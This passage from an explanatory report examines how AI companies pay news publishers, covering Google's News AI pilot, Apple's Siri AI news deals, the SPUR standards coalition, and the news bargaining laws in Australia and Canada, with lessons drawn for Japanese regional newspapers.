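Google runs a pilot programme that pays publishers for content it uses to develop AI features, such as article summaries and audio briefings. *グーグルのNews AIパイロット、提携パブリッシャーが400社超に拡大 地域メディアもライセンス対象へ* (久遠, 2026) reports that more than 400 publishers had joined by October 2026. They include CNN, the Financial Times, Forbes, Axios and, more recently, local outlets. The Information had reported in September that Google was making trial payments to about 100 publishers, a figure that may refer to an earlier stage or a narrower group.

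Publishers that opt out of AI Overviews reportedly risk exclusion from the pilot, even though these payments aren't a general licence fee for the Overviews. Tobitt, citing the New York Post, concludes that the deals mean publishers can't opt out, which would mean Google is partly paying them to commit to staying in.

A publisher that declines Google's payments must still opt out separately to stop Google from using its articles. If it does nothing, AI Overviews can use them for free. If it joins the pilot, it is paid but reportedly gives up its right to opt out. If it opts out, it loses both the payments and any visits the AI answers were sending it.

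The condition discourages the publishers with the most valuable news from testing the opt-out, which makes it harder to find out whether AI Overviews are worse without them. Google could argue that the condition is fair because a buyer doesn't normally pay a supplier that withdraws its goods, but that would be more convincing if Google paid every publisher that stayed.

A paid deal can also leave a publisher worse off if the buyer uses the content to replace the publisher. The newsletter writer アヨハタ argues that this happened with Reddit's licensing deal with Google, which harmed Reddit more the more it sold. Some American outlets seem wary for similar reasons. Google showed the Washington Post, NPR and People Inc. a tool for summarising news articles in February 2026, and they responded with little enthusiasm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Pitches AI News Summary Tool to Skittish Media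 Outlets* (2026).

Around the start of December, Apple announced its own deals to use news in the answers of its assistant, Siri AI. The first partners include the Associated Press, CNN, the BBC and South Korea's Chosun Ilbo, and answers will link to their sources, according to ITmedia NEWS's *Apple、「Siri AI」のニュース回答強化で報道機関と商業契約 BBCやAP通信など* (2026). No Japanese publisher is among them yet, though Apple plans to add more partners. The deals show that a large company will sometimes pay without a law requiring it to. They also support the worry that payment goes to famous news organisations, since all four named partners are large.

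### What SPUR can and can't do

Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR), the publishers' coalition that NSK joined in October, is mostly trying to measure how much AI services use its members' articles. The BBC, the Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, Sky News and the Associated Press helped start it as a non-profit in February 2026. It is developing technology to track this use, including use without permission, and a common framework for licences, アヨハタ reports, citing an Asahi article.

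A shared standard would help the regional newspaper more than the BBC, which can afford its own engineers and lawyers. If all licences used the same method to count retrievals, the newspaper could compare offers without designing its own measurement system. But the standard would depend on data from AI companies, and a company that refuses to license articles has little reason to report how it uses them.

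SPUR doesn't negotiate for its members or set prices, so each member still has to make its own deals. That probably keeps SPUR clear of competition law problems, but it leaves a regional newspaper like the one in the table with better information and the same 5 million yen of bargaining power.

NSK is a supporting organisation of SPUR. The Asahi joined in November as a general member, the first news organisation in Asia to do so, and will help write the standards. Japanese newspapers therefore have some influence over how the standards count use, although the paper helping to write them is one of the country's largest.

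Collective licensing would go further, with a single body granting permission for many publishers and dividing the income, as music collecting societies do for songwriters. Yahoo has become the first company to take a licence under one such scheme for AI, according to a Digiday headline that アヨハタ lists.

### Lessons from Australia and Canada

Two countries have passed laws to make technology companies pay for news. Both laws tested whether the companies would pay or stop carrying news, although neither was written for AI answers.

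Under Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, passed in February 2021, the government can designate a platform, which then has to bargain with news publishers. If the talks fail, an arbitrator chooses one side's final offer, which discourages both from making extreme demands. Facebook removed news from its Australian service for about a week, until the government agreed to amendments. Google and Facebook then signed deals before the government designated either of them. Rod Sims, who chaired the country's competition authority at the time, later put the deals' value at more than 200 million Australian dollars a year.

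In March 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals with Australian publishers. The government responded that December with a plan to charge large platforms whether or not they carried news, so that blocking news would no longer save them money. Platforms that paid publishers would be charged less.

Canada's Online News Act became law in June 2023, and Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there that August. It didn't restore the news after a week, as it had in Australia in 2021. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated a year later that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms. Google kept linking to news and agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, well below the 172 million that the government had estimated. A new body divides the money largely according to journalists' paid hours, so a paper gets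 credit for the time spent reporting a story even if few people ask about it.

The threat to drop news is real, but it was more believable from Meta than it would be from an AI search service, because people use Facebook mainly for other things. A search service that can't answer questions about this morning's events is less useful, and Google kept news in its results in both countries. Unlike Meta, though, an AI search service could stop using Japanese newspapers and still answer questions about the news from official notices, broadcasters and free websites. The commuter would still learn when the bridge will reopen, but probably wouldn't learn that wires inside the cables can be snapped by hand.

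Australia's record on small publishers is mixed. Facebook refused deals to SBS, a public broadcaster, and to The Conversation, a site for articles by academics. The code didn't help them because the government hadn't designated Facebook under it. Regional papers did better. The competition authority let their association, Country Press Australia, bargain for its members, and the association reached terms with both Google and Facebook. For Japan's regional newspapers, permission to bargain together might help more than another standard or pilot scheme.
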